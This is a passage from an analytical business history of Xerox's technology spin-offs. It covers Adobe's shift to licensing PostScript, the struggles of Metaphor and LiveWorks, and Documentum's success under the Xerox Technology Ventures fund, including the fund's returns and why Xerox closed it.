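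This plan closely resembled the way Xerox sold the Star, and Adobe would have needed its own sales force and repair service. But the founders may not have got the idea from Xerox. In the Computer History Museum's *Adobe Systems* (2002), a talk by both men, Warnock said about six other startups had much the same plan. Selling complete systems was common in the industry, so Adobe's first plan is weak evidence that people who left Xerox continued to follow its dominant logic.

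Gordon Bell of DEC, who had helped bring about the Ethernet alliance, was among the first to suggest that Adobe license its software instead of selling whole systems. DEC had computers and printers but was struggling with the software that connected them, and Bell asked to use Adobe's. Geschke, whom Bell had taught in graduate school, recalled his advice as "don't do the whole system". The founders refused because they still intended to build and sell computers. According to Pearson's chapter, they also did not want to share their solution to the font problem. Warnock, however, did not believe they had solved it by May 1983, when Steve Jobs of Apple visited.

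Jobs had heard about Adobe from Bob Belleville, who had moved from Xerox to Apple. Apple was preparing to launch the Macintosh, whose only printer printed at 72 dots per inch, too coarse for business documents. Apple was also working with Canon on a laser printer but had no good way to connect it to the Macintosh. Jobs told Adobe's founders that he needed only their software, not their computer or printer.

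Geschke told Chesbrough and Rosenbloom that Jobs first asked Adobe to sell him the software, and the founders refused. Jobs later asked for a license instead. During the same months he offered $5 million for the whole company, which the founders also refused because they had only just left Xerox and did not want to sell so soon. Geschke later said they finally accepted the license because, if people keep telling you that you have a business and it isn't the one you are in, you should change your business.

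Adobe and Apple signed a deal late in 1983. CreativePro's *Laying the Foundation*, which reproduces later pages of the same chapter, gives the terms. Apple paid $1.5 million in advance against royalties on PostScript and bought 20 percent of Adobe for $2.5 million. At that price, the whole company was worth $12.5 million, two and a half times what Jobs had offered for it. Adobe remained free to license PostScript to other manufacturers.

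### Royalties, fonts and switching costs

Adobe now had much less to build. It wrote the interpreter, helped manufacturers design the circuit boards that ran it, and prepared fonts. The manufacturers made the printers, sold them and dealt with the customers.

Writing the PostScript interpreter was expensive. The code for Apple's printer, the LaserWriter, went into permanent memory chips, where mistakes would be hard to correct, so Adobe's engineers spent much of 1984 testing it for failures. Once the code was finished, each additional copy cost Adobe very little. Apple also paid Adobe $1.5 million before selling any LaserWriters, whereas Haloid had spent about $2,000 on each 914 copier before a customer paid anything.

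Adobe's revenue was $83,000 in 1983 and $2.2 million in 1984, or $2.5 million according to the Los Angeles Times (1989). The history of Adobe attributes 68 percent of the 1984 figure to royalty payments from Apple. That is $1.5 million, the same as the advance, so most of Adobe's revenue that year seems to have been payment for printers that Apple had not yet sold. An Adobe timeline shows revenue of $16 million in 1986, when the company went public, $39 million in 1987 and $83 million in 1988. Adobe had 291 employees in 1988, or about $285,000 in revenue per employee. By June 2000, Adobe's market value exceeded Xerox's.

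Adobe licensed fonts along with PostScript, and the fonts helped sell it. Adobe obtained Times and Helvetica from Linotype, an old and respected maker of typesetting equipment. Warnock explained that the license mainly covered the names. Another company could copy Helvetica's shapes but not use its name, and designers would not trust the font under a different one. Compugraphic, a larger typesetting company, had wanted control over both its fonts and PostScript, but Adobe refused.

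Linotype also agreed to work with Adobe on a PostScript typesetter. A customer could check a page on an office printer and then send the same file to a typesetting shop for a sharper version in the same fonts. Typesetter makers had sold fonts that worked only on their own machines, so Linotype was giving up some of its hold on its customers.

As more printers used PostScript, software companies had more reason to support it, and each program that did so made the printers more useful. Microsoft was one of the first companies to add support. IBM licensed PostScript in 1986, and Hewlett-Packard, which had its own printer language, followed. An office with PostScript files, fonts and programs could not make full use of them on a printer that did not run the language.

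However, customers were tied more to the language than to Adobe, since any company could write its own interpreter. Geschke said that three or four years after the LaserWriter came out, someone counted 70 developers trying to do so, and that none took Adobe's business. Donald Knuth, a computer scientist who had written his own typesetting system, gave a technical reason. Small rounding errors can spoil a shape, and he said other companies' versions ran into such problems every few days.

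A larger challenge came in 1989, when Apple and Microsoft announced a rival font format, TrueType, and a competing version of PostScript. Adobe promised to publish its own font format and developed software that displayed its fonts well on screens. In 1993 it introduced PDF, a document format that Warnock had derived from PostScript. Adobe again gave away one part, the program for reading the documents, and charged for the program that created them, according to Entrepreneur's *Dr. Charles M. Geschke & John E. Warnock*.

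### Apple, Canon and the price of memory

Chesbrough and Rosenbloom argue that PostScript might never have become so valuable if Adobe had kept its first plan. One large advantage of licensing was that Apple, IBM and Hewlett-Packard, which competed with one another, could all buy from a company that made no printers. If they had licensed Interpress from Xerox, they would have depended on a rival for a central part of their products. This is a better reason to doubt that Xerox could have done what Adobe did than Adams's failure to think of it.

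Adobe's first plan, to sell complete systems, might have produced a smaller company rather than a failure. Metaphor, another spin-off founded in 1982, sold complete systems and did poorly, but Interleaf sold complete publishing systems and found customers. Steve Kirsch, who sold competing software, recalled that Interleaf was quite popular with technical writers.

Licensing also depended on changes that Adobe did not control. Laser printers used copier technology and broke down the way copiers did. Canon put the parts most likely to fail into a cartridge that customers could replace, so a computer company could sell laser printers without a repair force like Xerox's.

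The other obstacle was the price of memory. The LaserWriter cost Apple about $7,000 to build, which was also the price it planned to charge. Apple's marketing staff objected, but Jobs insisted on going ahead, and the price of memory chips halved shortly before the launch in January 1985. If Xerox had published Interpress in 1981, printer makers would probably have had to wait several years to put it in a machine many offices could afford.

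A comparison with QMS, a printer manufacturer in Alabama, shows Apple's part in the outcome. QMS licensed PostScript, used the same Canon printing mechanism and introduced its printer a month before Apple did. But QMS had little ability to sell or distribute the printer, and it had little effect on the market.

Apple had a much larger sales organization than Adobe, and it had the Macintosh, which showed users a page on the screen before they printed it. A small company called Aldus supplied PageMaker, a program for arranging text and pictures on the page. Aldus's founder, Paul Brainerd, compared desktop publishing to a three-legged stool whose legs were PostScript, Apple's machines and PageMaker.

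Bell's offer suggests that Adobe could have become a licensing company without Apple. It would probably have grown more slowly, because DEC wanted software to improve its office printing and had no cheap graphical computer to sell to page designers.

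## Metaphor and LiveWorks: two ventures that kept Xerox's way of selling

Within a year, Adobe gave up its plan to sell complete systems. Metaphor Computer Systems, which two Xerox executives founded in 1982, went ahead with a similar plan. LiveWorks, a 1992 Xerox venture, also sold complete systems. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom contrast these two companies with 3Com, Adobe and SynOptics. They picked their six cases to illustrate different approaches, and deliberately included ventures whose business model had hardly changed. The link between changing the model and succeeding is therefore weak evidence by itself, and their argument depends heavily on the details of each case.

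### Questioning a database without a programmer

David Liddle, who had negotiated the Ethernet licenses for Xerox, also ran the group that developed the Star. Donald Massaro, who headed Xerox's office products division, had run the disk-drive maker Shugart, which Xerox bought. Liddle said in *Oral History of David Liddle* (Hsu and Fairbairn, 2020) that he and Massaro left because Xerox moved the Star's sales staff into its larger sales organization and told him it did not want to go further into computing. He expected a sales chief responsible for $7 or $8 billion of products to spend little time on $70 or $100 million of them.

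They first offered Xerox a partnership in which the new company would resell the Star with different software while it developed another machine, which it would also build for Xerox. Xerox's venture investment arm thought they wanted too much money and doubted the market was good. Other investors had made a lot of money from Massaro's work at Shugart, and the two men raised what they needed without much trouble.

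Large companies kept their sales and price records on mainframes, the big central computers that specialists ran. A marketing manager who wanted to know how a detergent was selling in each region usually had to ask a programmer to write a program that extracted the figures, and then wait. With Metaphor's system, the manager picked the items on a screen with icons like the Star's. The software turned those choices into a query in SQL, a standard language for questioning databases. For the detergent, the query might look like this:

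`SELECT region, SUM(sales) FROM orders WHERE brand = 'X' GROUP BY region`

This totals brand X's sales in each region. The manager could then draw arrows on the screen to send the answer to a spreadsheet, a chart and a printed report. The system could save the sequence and repeat it for every brand or region. Market research groups at large companies such as Procter & Gamble used it, according to InfoWorld (1988).

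Metaphor sold this software only with its own hardware and through its own sales force. Its workstations shared disks on a central server over Ethernet, so each one needed little more than a screen, a processor and memory. Liddle recalled a price of $4,000 per workstation, compared with $13,000 for a Star.

By 1988 Metaphor had about 125 installations and had raised $60 million, according to the trade publication Tech Monitor. Its 1987 revenue was $39.7 million, almost the same as Adobe's, but Hambrecht's firm and Apple had together put only $5 million into Adobe's shares before Adobe went public. IBM bought Metaphor in 1991. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom did not learn the exact price, only that it was less than investors had put in.

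### Liddle's defense and the comparison with Adobe

Liddle told Chesbrough and Rosenbloom in 1999 that the business model had not been the problem. He said that when Metaphor started, there were no standards to build on and no packaged software, and "the only choice was to do the entire system", as everybody did at the time. He added that stores could not have sold such a product, because it needed salespeople who understood it.

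Chesbrough and Rosenbloom find this plausible but reply that Adobe faced much the same conditions. When its founders, Geschke and Warnock, left PARC, there was no standard for describing letters mathematically to a laser printer and no obvious way to distribute such software. The two came to believe that their own plan to sell complete systems would have failed. They thought Metaphor's founders had learned that approach at Xerox, and Warnock said that Metaphor "took the Xerox business model with them."

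The comparison between Adobe and Metaphor is weaker than it looks because their products needed different things from other companies. Adobe's interpreter was one part of a printer, and DEC and Apple had both asked for it. Metaphor's software needed a computer with a sharp graphical screen, a mouse and a network connection. The IBM PC of 1982 did not meet these requirements, and the Macintosh would not be released for more than a year.

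The most likely alternative to Metaphor's own hardware was a workstation from a company such as Sun, which also started in 1982. Xerox later moved the Star's software to Sun's machines and resold them. So Metaphor could probably have given up its own hardware earlier than it did, but it's doubtful that the company could have started without any.

The sales force would have been harder still to replace. Metaphor's customers were departments of large corporations, and its system had to connect to mainframes that other people in those corporations controlled. Value-added resellers, like those that sold Ungermann-Bass's networks, might have handled such sales, but computer stores probably could not have.

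Liddle's later account gives some support to Warnock's view of where the plan came from. The founders' first idea was to resell the Star itself, and they had left Xerox partly because they lost control of a sales force. However, Liddle also said that selling complete systems was common in the industry, so they could have arrived at the same plan without Xerox's influence.

### Metaphor's late move to software

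Metaphor kept close to its first business model in its early years but not in its last three, although Chesbrough and Rosenbloom write that it changed the model very little. In 1988 IBM bought a stake in Metaphor and arranged to sell a version of Metaphor's software for IBM personal computers. In 1990 Metaphor stopped selling its own hardware and put the software on machines from other makers, including Compaq.

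The same year, IBM and Metaphor formed a joint venture, Patriot Partners, to write software that would make programs easier to move between different kinds of computer. IBM would sell the software on its own machines, and Metaphor could sell it to other hardware makers, Tech Monitor reported. Adobe had reached a similar arrangement with Apple in late 1983, more than six years earlier. So Metaphor did change its model, but late, after spending a great deal of money on the first one.

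The timing of the loss also complicates the story, because much of it seems to have come after Metaphor had begun to move away from its own hardware. IBM reportedly paid $15 million for its stake in 1988, and Tech Monitor later put the stake at 10 percent. If both figures are right, the price valued the whole company at about $150 million, two and a half times the $60 million it had raised. Other buyers would probably have valued it lower, since IBM may have paid extra for access to the technology.

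Bad luck probably hurt Metaphor too. It had filed to go public when the stock market crashed in October 1987, which stopped the offering. Adobe had gone public the year before. A successful offering could have given Metaphor's early investors a profit and the company more time.

Metaphor also came to depend on IBM, which was its shareholder, its partner and a seller of its software. According to Tech Monitor, IBM bought the company once it was clear their work would conflict with Taligent, IBM's new software venture with Apple. Liddle, however, told Hsu and Fairbairn that IBM feared a rival, probably Microsoft, would buy Metaphor first. Under either account, a low price could reflect Metaphor's weak bargaining position as well as poor results.

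Separate accounts for hardware, software and selling would help show whether Metaphor's problem was the cost of building and selling complete systems or a lack of demand for the product. If it was cost, the software should have earned a profit once Metaphor stopped making machines, whereas weak demand should have kept sales low even among customers who could run the software on computers they already owned. Metaphor closed in 1994, which could point to weak demand, but by then it was an IBM subsidiary and Liddle had left.

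Some evidence suggests that the product was useful. Tech Monitor's *IBM hides Metaphor’s Data Interpretation System light under a bushel* reports a survey that put its potential benefit at up to 5.3 percent of a customer's annual sales. That figure is a potential maximum, though, and doesn't show what customers actually gained or would pay.

The amount of capital Metaphor needed is the best argument against its business model. Metaphor matched Adobe's revenue in 1987, so it had found customers. But designing and building computers and employing people to sell them took many times the investment Adobe had needed before its public offering, so even a popular product might have given Metaphor's investors a poor return.

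### LiveWorks sells an electronic whiteboard

The Liveboard was an electronic whiteboard that PARC developed in its research on how groups work together. A computer recorded what someone wrote on one board and sent it over a network to a second board, which displayed it, so people in different cities could mark up the same plan during a meeting. PARC's developers in California used the boards to work with Xerox staff elsewhere.

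Xerox set up LiveWorks in 1992 to sell them, while a Xerox fund was also investing in ventures from Xerox's laboratories. The first customers were other parts of Xerox. When the company decided to expand, it recruited a Xerox technologist as manager. The first managers identified several technical problems to fix, but they sold to anyone who would buy instead of choosing a particular group of customers.

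The boards were expensive to make, so LiveWorks earned no profit even though its revenue peaked at more than $14 million. Xerox's sales force did not sell the boards effectively. LiveWorks did not explore other approaches, such as licensing the technology to manufacturers, until near the end. Xerox closed it in 1997 after losing tens of millions of dollars.

Mark Myers, Xerox's chief technical officer, described the mistake at a 1999 workshop. Xerox had expected to "work out the business concept someplace after we got to market". Its managers were sure that customers existed but "couldn't figure out how to make money".

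Chesbrough and Rosenbloom use LiveWorks to support two different claims. In their chapter for Branscomb and colleagues, they use it to show what happens when a company launches a technology without a clear business model. In their 2002 paper, they present it alongside Metaphor as a venture that borrowed heavily from Xerox's model. Both claims could be true, since managers without a plan might build and sell things the way Xerox always had. But Myers's account fits the first claim better, because he describes people who had not decided how to earn money and does not mention anyone rejecting an idea because it differed from the copier business.

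Liddle's experience with the Star suggests one reason why the sales force did poorly. He thought $70 million of products would get little attention from people selling billions of dollars' worth of copiers, and LiveWorks never sold even a quarter that much. Yet the same sales force did well with software from Documentum, another Xerox venture of the 1990s. Selling through Xerox's salespeople was therefore not enough to make a product fail, although it may have suited software better than an expensive new kind of hardware.

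### Other reasons the Liveboard may have failed

In the same collection, Myers and his colleague George Hartmann list problems with the product and its market. The price was high, and LiveWorks had few opportunities to lower its costs by making more boards. The first boards ran on Unix, but customers wanted something compatible with the computers they had, so Xerox switched to Microsoft Windows. SynOptics had gained a great deal by working with equipment its customers already owned. The switch to Windows likewise made LiveWorks's board easier to fit into an office, but it also took away some of the technology that had set the board apart.

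A board's main attraction was its link to another board, but this also made it hard to sell. A customer with two offices had to put a board in each before finding out whether the staff would use them. Haloid had solved a similar problem for the 914 with a cheap lease.

The table lists four possible causes and the evidence that would support each of them.

| Possible cause | What is known | Evidence that would support it |
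|---|---|---|
| High price | Hartmann and Myers call the price high but give no figure | Orders rise sharply after a price cut or a cheap rental offer |
| Immature hardware | The first managers found several technical problems | Frequent repairs and returns; orders improve once the boards work reliably |
| Weak demand | Early buyers were parts of Xerox, which had reasons of its own to use the boards | Outside customers with reliable, cheap boards seldom use them |
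| Poor business model | LiveWorks built boards at high cost and considered licensing only late | Another firm earns a profit from much the same board by making or selling it differently |

Price overlaps with the business model, because LiveWorks chose how to make the boards and how to charge for them. If a price cut brought in orders but every board sold at a loss, that would suggest the problem was manufacturing cost. The problem would more likely be how LiveWorks charged if it could make money by renting out the same boards.

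Hartmann and Myers also describe a way of scoring risk that shows how hard it is to tell from a failure alone what caused it. They estimate a rough probability of success for each of six things: solving the remaining technical problems, having the necessary skills and related technologies, meeting the specification, having the means to make and sell the product, standing out from competitors, and having a business model that works.

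Suppose all six have to go right, and each independently has a 70 percent chance. The venture would then succeed about 12 percent of the time (0.7⁶), and about two-thirds of the failed ventures would have had a sound business model. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show why the commercial failure of a promising technology is not enough to conclude that the business model was bad.

Xerox's ownership of LiveWorks may have mattered too. Chesbrough's *The governance and performance of Xerox's technology spin-off companies* argues that a spin-off in an uncertain market needs governance that encourages it to experiment and adapt. 3Com had to satisfy outside investors when it ran out of money. Xerox could keep covering LiveWorks's losses, so LiveWorks may have been under less pressure to try something else.

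LiveWorks's order books, repair records and board minutes could help separate these causes. But Xerox had a legal dispute with three professional managers the venture had hired from outside, and the settlement terms kept some facts about the venture's failure from Chesbrough.

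## Documentum and Xerox Technology Ventures: a fund inside the parent

Documentum, a software company that Xerox also owned at first, did far better than LiveWorks. It started with money from Xerox Technology Ventures (XTV), a fund that Xerox set up in 1989 and organized like an independent venture capital firm. The fund earned several times what Xerox invested, but Xerox closed it after about seven years instead of the planned ten.

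### Why Xerox set up the fund

*The Determinants of Corporate Venture Capital Success* (Gompers and Lerner, 2000) traces Xerox Technology Ventures to two events in 1988. Senior Xerox managers were in long and painful negotiations over the departure of ParcPlace, a spin-off that would sell PARC's Smalltalk programming language. The same year, Douglas Smith and Robert Alexander published *Fumbling the Future*, a book about how Xerox developed a personal computer and failed to make a business of it. Tech Monitor reported that David Kearns, by then Xerox's chairman, took a copy to Robert Adams, the executive who had argued with Adobe's founders about opening Interpress, and told him he did not want this to happen again.

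Kearns set up a task force, and Adams joined it. Xerox had invested in young companies before, including Apple and the telephone equipment maker Rolm. Those stakes made money, but Xerox had bought them without a settled policy. Two funds it started in the early 1980s did poorly, mostly because people at Xerox disagreed about what to invest in.

The task force wanted to stop technology from "leaking out of the company", as Adams put it, and considered two options. Xerox could sue researchers who left with its technology, but California's courts gave employers little protection, and lawsuits might have discouraged good researchers from joining. Or it could invest in the people who wanted to leave. Kearns chose to invest and committed $30 million. He considered running the program jointly with an established venture capital firm, but decided that a partner would make the new fund too formal.

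The task force worried mainly about losing ownership of technology, while Chesbrough and Rosenbloom's explanation concerns how a technology earns money once somebody owns it. The fund's terms mattered for both.

### The terms

In an ordinary venture capital fund, outside investors supply most of the money, and a few partners choose the investments and keep a share of the gains. XTV was a division of Xerox, but its three partners negotiated an agreement that copied most of this arrangement. They would get 20 percent of the gains, and Xerox would get the other 80 percent. The partners would also get 2 percent of the fund, or $600,000, each year for salaries and administration. The fund was to last ten years, although Xerox could dissolve it after five under certain conditions.

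The partners' only goal was to earn the highest return they could. They could spend up to $2 million at any one time without permission, but needed approval for more from a board of Xerox's chief executive, chief financial officer and chief patent counsel. They decided for themselves when to sell or close a company. They also insisted on a written procedure for taking technology out of Xerox, because vague arrangements had caused disputes in earlier corporate funds.

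Each venture became a separate company with its own board. XTV usually hired the chief executive from outside, because the partners doubted that a large corporation would have people who knew how to manage a new company's money. Xerox's lawyers wanted to reward employees with "phantom stock", a bonus that depended on how well the unit did, but the partners insisted on options to buy real shares at a price fixed in advance. An employee with an option at $1 would gain $23 a share if the company later went public at $24. The partners also thought ordinary shares would make it easier to attract outside investors.

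Xerox expected to give up control of these companies. According to Tech Monitor, Xerox began with 80 percent of a company's shares and gave the rest to the engineers and the manager. The partners expected Xerox's stake to fall to between 20 and 50 percent after several rounds of outside investment. They wanted it to be below half when a company went public, so that Xerox would not have to include the company in its balance sheet.

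The ventures could also ignore some of Xerox's rules about products. Xerox normally designed a machine so that people could use and repair it in almost any country, and wrote manuals in many languages. An XTV company could start with a few technically minded customers who cared more about performance than manuals. It could also sell cheap products. Adams said Xerox's salespeople, who were used to machines costing tens of thousands of dollars, "would scoff at selling a $1,000 item".

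One of the early companies, ChannelBind, made a device for binding small numbers of pages. It had sales of $5 million in 1991, its second year, helped by Xerox's overseas marketing companies and space on Xerox's stand at trade shows. About three years after it began, the fund had organized 14 companies. Eleven were still running, two had closed and Xerox had taken one back. Adams had spent nearly all of the $30 million and was looking for more money, mostly from outside Xerox.

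### A decade of plans for document software

Document management software handles a company's contracts, manuals, drawings and reports, which don't fit neatly into database tables the way payroll and sales figures do. It keeps these files on a shared server, with a database entry for each one. The entry might record who wrote the document, which version it is, who may change it and who still has to approve it. While an employee has a file checked out for editing, nobody else can change it. When the employee checks it back in, the software saves a new version and can send it to the next person for approval.

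Xerox had run many projects in this field for more than ten years without shipping a product. XTV's partners thought the field was promising and recruited Howard Shao, an engineering executive from the database company Ingres. Shao brought in John Newton, a colleague from Ingres.

Shao and Newton spent six months studying Xerox's technology and the market. Shao read several business plans of over 300 pages each, all for products that Xerox never shipped. They also examined other companies' software and spent a lot of time with customers. Xerox already knew a good deal about what those customers needed. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom describe an earlier Xerox study, Express, which had shown how large companies struggled to coordinate documents such as reports on clinical drug trials for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

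According to Gompers and Lerner, Xerox planned its software for mainframes, which many organizations were replacing with networked personal computers. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom add that PARC's researchers were building on Xerox's own hardware, which did not work with customers' equipment. Either way, customers would have had to install a whole new system to use the software.

Shao and Newton set aside PARC's code and designed a product for the computers that customers already owned. Dinger's *Documentum, Inc*, a company history, traces the product to software that Xerox wrote in the early 1980s for its laser printing division. The founders seem to have taken Xerox's understanding of the problem more than its programs. They had also spent about ten years building databases, and Shao said in an ArgonDigital interview, *Howard Shao*, that keeping track of documents is very similar. He also said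 he had once worked for a company, which he didn't name, that was famous for its technology "but not much of solutions". That experience led him to start with the customer's problem when he founded Documentum.

### Documentum finds a market

Documentum incorporated in January 1990, with Adams as chairman and Shao as chief executive. Xerox supplied $3.5 million and free space at the back of a warehouse in Hayward, California. The Xerox name also helped the founders get meetings with the heads of computing at very large companies. Around the time of the Gulf War, independent investors became much less willing to back new technology companies, but XTV kept funding Documentum. This support helped Documentum get well ahead of its rivals.

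The first product, still a test version, brought in $500,000 in 1992. *Documentum* (Davies, 2009), a set of slides for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, lists Boeing and the drug company Syntex as the first two customers. Both urgently needed to change how they worked. Boeing was retooling, and Syntex was in trouble and losing an estimated $1 million for every day of delay.

At first Documentum offered a general platform for any company with a lot of documents. Jeffrey Miller, who took over from Shao as chief executive in 1993, thought this was too broad. He hired Geoffrey Moore, a marketing consultant who advised new companies to concentrate on one use in one industry. Documentum's staff identified 75 possible uses and chose one, the application a drug company makes to the FDA to sell a new drug.

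Drug companies' applications for approval ran to hundreds of thousands of pages. Documentum estimated that a company lost $5 million in revenue on a major drug for each week the approval process took. Saving a month would be worth about $20 million, which made the software's value easy to explain. Documentum adapted its software to handle the applications and sold it to Merck and Glaxo, and other drug companies followed. Revenue rose from $2 million in 1993 to more than $10 million in 1994, with 70 percent of it from drug companies. Documentum then moved into chemicals and manufacturing, and in 1995 it made its first profit, on revenue of $25.5 million.

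Documentum, like Adobe, did well after it narrowed its plan. But Xerox had already described the market Documentum chose in 1993 in Express. Xerox had thus identified a valuable use for the technology years earlier, but lacked a product that fitted the customer's computers. This supports only part of the business-model explanation. Xerox's habit of selling complete systems could explain the choice of hardware, but its managers had not overlooked the customers.

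### XSoft, the division Xerox kept

In August 1991 Xerox created XSoft, a division that would also sell software for managing documents. It combined two Xerox units in Sunnyvale, California, and was to work closely with PARC. Tech Monitor reported that XSoft's main products used GlobalView, and that GlobalView, a descendant of the Star's software, ran on personal computers, Sun workstations and Xerox's 6085 machines. DocuTeam, a program for GlobalView, let groups create and revise shared files. When Xerox announced GlobalView in 1990, however, its server software ran only on a Xerox minicomputer. Versions for other systems were supposed to follow by mid-1991.

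XSoft earned little compared with Documentum. By 1995 Xerox had sold many of XSoft's businesses, and others later became separate ventures. Documentum was a wholly owned Xerox subsidiary until October 1993, so for two years Xerox funded two competing attempts to sell much the same product.

This is one of the fairest comparisons between Xerox and its ventures, because both groups had the same parent, could draw on the same research and entered the market at nearly the same time. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the business model. XSoft inherited a collection of office programs and their customers, while Documentum started with two people and one problem to solve. Documentum's founders also had experience with databases, which would probably have helped under any business model.

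### Documentum's value in 1996

Documentum went public in February 1996. It had planned to sell 1.8 million shares at $12 to $14 each, but sold them at $24 and raised $43.2 million. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom value the whole company at $323 million, while Gompers and Lerner put it at $351 million.

The lower figure is easy to reproduce. According to Tech Monitor, existing shareholders would keep 86.6 percent of the company, so the 1.8 million new shares made up the other 13.4 percent. That gives about 13.4 million shares in total, worth $322 million at the offering price of $24. Chesbrough and Rosenbloom describe their figure as the value at the end of the first day of trading, but it looks more like the value at the offering price.

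The higher figure could come from a higher price or from counting more shares. A value of $351 million means about $26 a share with 13.4 million shares, or 14.6 million shares at $24 each. The larger count is possible if it included employees' unexercised options. The difference is less than 10 percent and hardly affects the judgement of Documentum or the fund.

Xerox held 37.9 percent of Documentum before the offering and about 33 percent after it. Its stake was worth roughly $106 million at the offering price, so Documentum probably produced almost half of what the fund earned.

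### The fund's return

Gompers and Lerner estimate that the $30 million fund made capital gains of $219 million. They assume that Xerox sold its shares in each company on the day the company went public, and they value its remaining investments in private companies at 25 percent below cost.

They also calculate an internal rate of return, which takes account of how long the money was tied up. It is the yearly rate r at which all the payments into and out of the fund balance:

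Σ Cₜ / (1 + r)ᵗ = 0,

where Cₜ is the payment in year t, negative when Xerox puts money in and positive when it gets money back. For Xerox, after the partners had taken their share, r was at least 56 percent a year. Independent funds that began in 1989 earned 13.7 percent on average, and a fund at the bottom of the top quarter earned 20.4 percent. Over five years, a dollar grows to $9.24 at 56 percent, $2.53 at 20.4 percent and $1.90 at 13.7 percent.

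The 56 percent annual return is consistent with the total gains. If Xerox put in $30 million and got it back with $175 million in gains, it received 6.8 times its money. At 56 percent a year, that takes about 4.3 years, a reasonable average holding period for a fund that invested gradually from 1989.

Xerox may have done even better, because it did not sell all its Documentum shares at the offering. The price had passed $45 by early May. Xerox's *Schedule 13G* of February 1997, a filing with securities regulators, lists 3.6 million shares, about a quarter of the company. Those shares were worth $87 million at the offering price and would have brought in $163 million at $45. Xerox's *Schedule 13G* of January 2000 shows that it held none by the end of 1999.

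However, the calculation counts only the money that went through the fund and leaves out what Xerox had spent on document research during the previous ten years. An outside investor would have had to obtain that knowledge some other way, so comparing XTV with independent funds makes XTV look better. Xerox's managers could fairly ignore the research spending in 1989, since the money was already gone. But the 56 percent measures only what Xerox earned by bringing the technology to market, and doesn't show whether the research had been a good investment.

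Some observers told Gompers and Lerner that XTV also made Xerox itself more willing to fund promising but risky projects, because managers feared that XTV would fund them instead and make them succeed. Nobody has put a value on this effect, and the fund's return does not include it.

### What the partners received

Estimates of the partners' share range from $44 million to $75 million, depending on the figure used for the fund's earnings and whether it covers the whole fund or only Xerox's share.

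| Figure used | What it is taken to mean | Total gains | Xerox's 80% | Partners' 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $219 million | Gains of the whole fund | $219 million | $175 million | $44 million |
| $219 million | What Xerox kept after paying the partners | $274 million | $219 million | $55 million |
| $300 million, from Adams | What Xerox kept after paying the partners | $375 million | $300 million | $75 million |

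Given the assumptions behind it, the $44 million estimate is probably the most reliable, because Lerner made the original calculation and he and Gompers treat the $219 million as the whole fund's gains. The estimate is a minimum because it assumes that Xerox sold early. Even this minimum comes to more than $14 million for each partner.

### Why Xerox closed the fund

Xerox ended XTV in 1996, the year Documentum went public, and replaced it with Xerox New Enterprises. The official reason was that XTV had not done what Xerox needed. *Putting Ideas to Work* (strategy+business, 1998), which draws mainly on interviews with Xerox staff, says the fund made money but "did little to move internal research to the market". Andrew Garman, a vice president of the new organization, complained that venture capitalists arrive late, want to be in the market within six months and care more about managers than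 about developing technology.

That is hard to reconcile with Documentum, which XTV supported for about two years before it had a product to sell. The complaint makes more sense from the PARC researchers' point of view, because Documentum's founders came from outside and set aside PARC's code, so its success did not bring PARC's own programs to customers.

Some people at Xerox also seem to have resented the fund. Three people involved in these events separately made the same accusation against it, off the record. Global Venturing's *Xerox sets up 250m corporate venture capital fund* reports that Xerox ended XTV because of "politics". Neither account proves that the partners' payouts were the cause, but Gompers and Lerner note that corporations often refuse to share profits with their fund managers because they fear having to make huge payments if the investments succeed.

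The pay at Xerox New Enterprises is better evidence. Xerox still set aside 20 percent of the shares in each new company for the people who ran it, and they could get rich from a public offering. But Gompers and Lerner write that the new organization paid its own managers much more like those of an ordinary corporate division. Xerox seems to have accepted large rewards for people who built companies but objected to them for people who chose which companies to build.

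There may also have been simpler reasons. Adams had spent most of the original money years earlier, and outside capital would have further reduced Xerox's control. Kearns, who created the fund, was no longer chairman, and new managers often close programs they associate with their predecessors. Resentment of the payouts probably contributed, but too little is on record about the decision to establish it as a cause.

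### Xerox New Enterprises

The new organization kept some of XTV's methods, such as hiring outsiders to run the business side of each company. The main differences were in control and in who could invest.

| | Xerox Technology Ventures | Xerox New Enterprises |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Highest financial return | Bring research outside the copier and printer business to market, with closer ties to Xerox's divisions |
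| Xerox's stake in a company | Expected to fall to 20–50 percent | Typically 80 percent |
| Outside venture investors | Welcome | Not sought |
| Pay of those who ran the program | 20 percent of the fund's gains | Close to that of a corporate division |
| Likely outcomes for a company | Public offering, sale, closure or repurchase by Xerox | Public offering with Xerox keeping a stake, return to Xerox, or closure |

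By 1998 it had ten companies. One of them, dpiX, made sensors to replace X-ray film. It also designed and made sharp flat-panel displays for aircraft cockpits, and a partner, Planar Advance, adapted them for military use. Another, Inxight, sold search and display software to companies such as Microsoft and Oracle, which built it into their own products. Inxight's president, Mohan Trikha, said that Xerox's top executives wanted to avoid competing directly with established software companies.

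Inxight's approach was much like Adobe's. Xerox could evidently set up a company with a business model quite unlike that of its copier business while keeping 80 percent of the shares. Global Venturing reports that Xerox New Enterprises was less successful than XTV but gives no figures. If that is right, allowing a new business model was not enough to repeat XTV's results, and the independence of the earlier companies may have mattered too. The companies also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

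### Success close to Xerox's own business

Gompers and Lerner point out that XTV's successes, such as Documentum and Document Sciences, were in fields close to document processing, Xerox's main business. They think this helped the fund, and they test that view on a much larger set of corporate investments.

Chesbrough and Rosenbloom's explanation does not easily account for this failure. If Xerox undervalued technologies because it judged them by its copier business, it should have had the least trouble with those closest to copying. Xerox recognized that document management was important and funded projects in the field for a decade, but shipped no product. Its established business model may have interfered later, when Xerox decided which computers the software should run on. Or the projects may have been badly managed.

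Documentum's own business model was also less of a break with Xerox's than those of 3Com or Adobe.

| | Xerox's copier business | Documentum |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Mainly large corporations and government offices | Large corporations |
| Selling | Its own sales force | Xerox's sales channels at first, then more of its own |
| Product | A complete system | Software for equipment the customer already owned |
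| Income | Equipment, service and supplies, rising with the number of copies | Software licenses and related services |

At the time of its offering, 75 of Documentum's 174 employees worked in sales and marketing. Xerox and its affiliates still accounted for 30 percent of its license revenue in 1995. Documentum resembled Metaphor, which did poorly, in its customers and its way of selling. It differed mainly in leaving the hardware to others, but it also started eight years later, when large companies already had networks of personal computers that could run its software. The difference in results could therefore be due to the business model or the later start.

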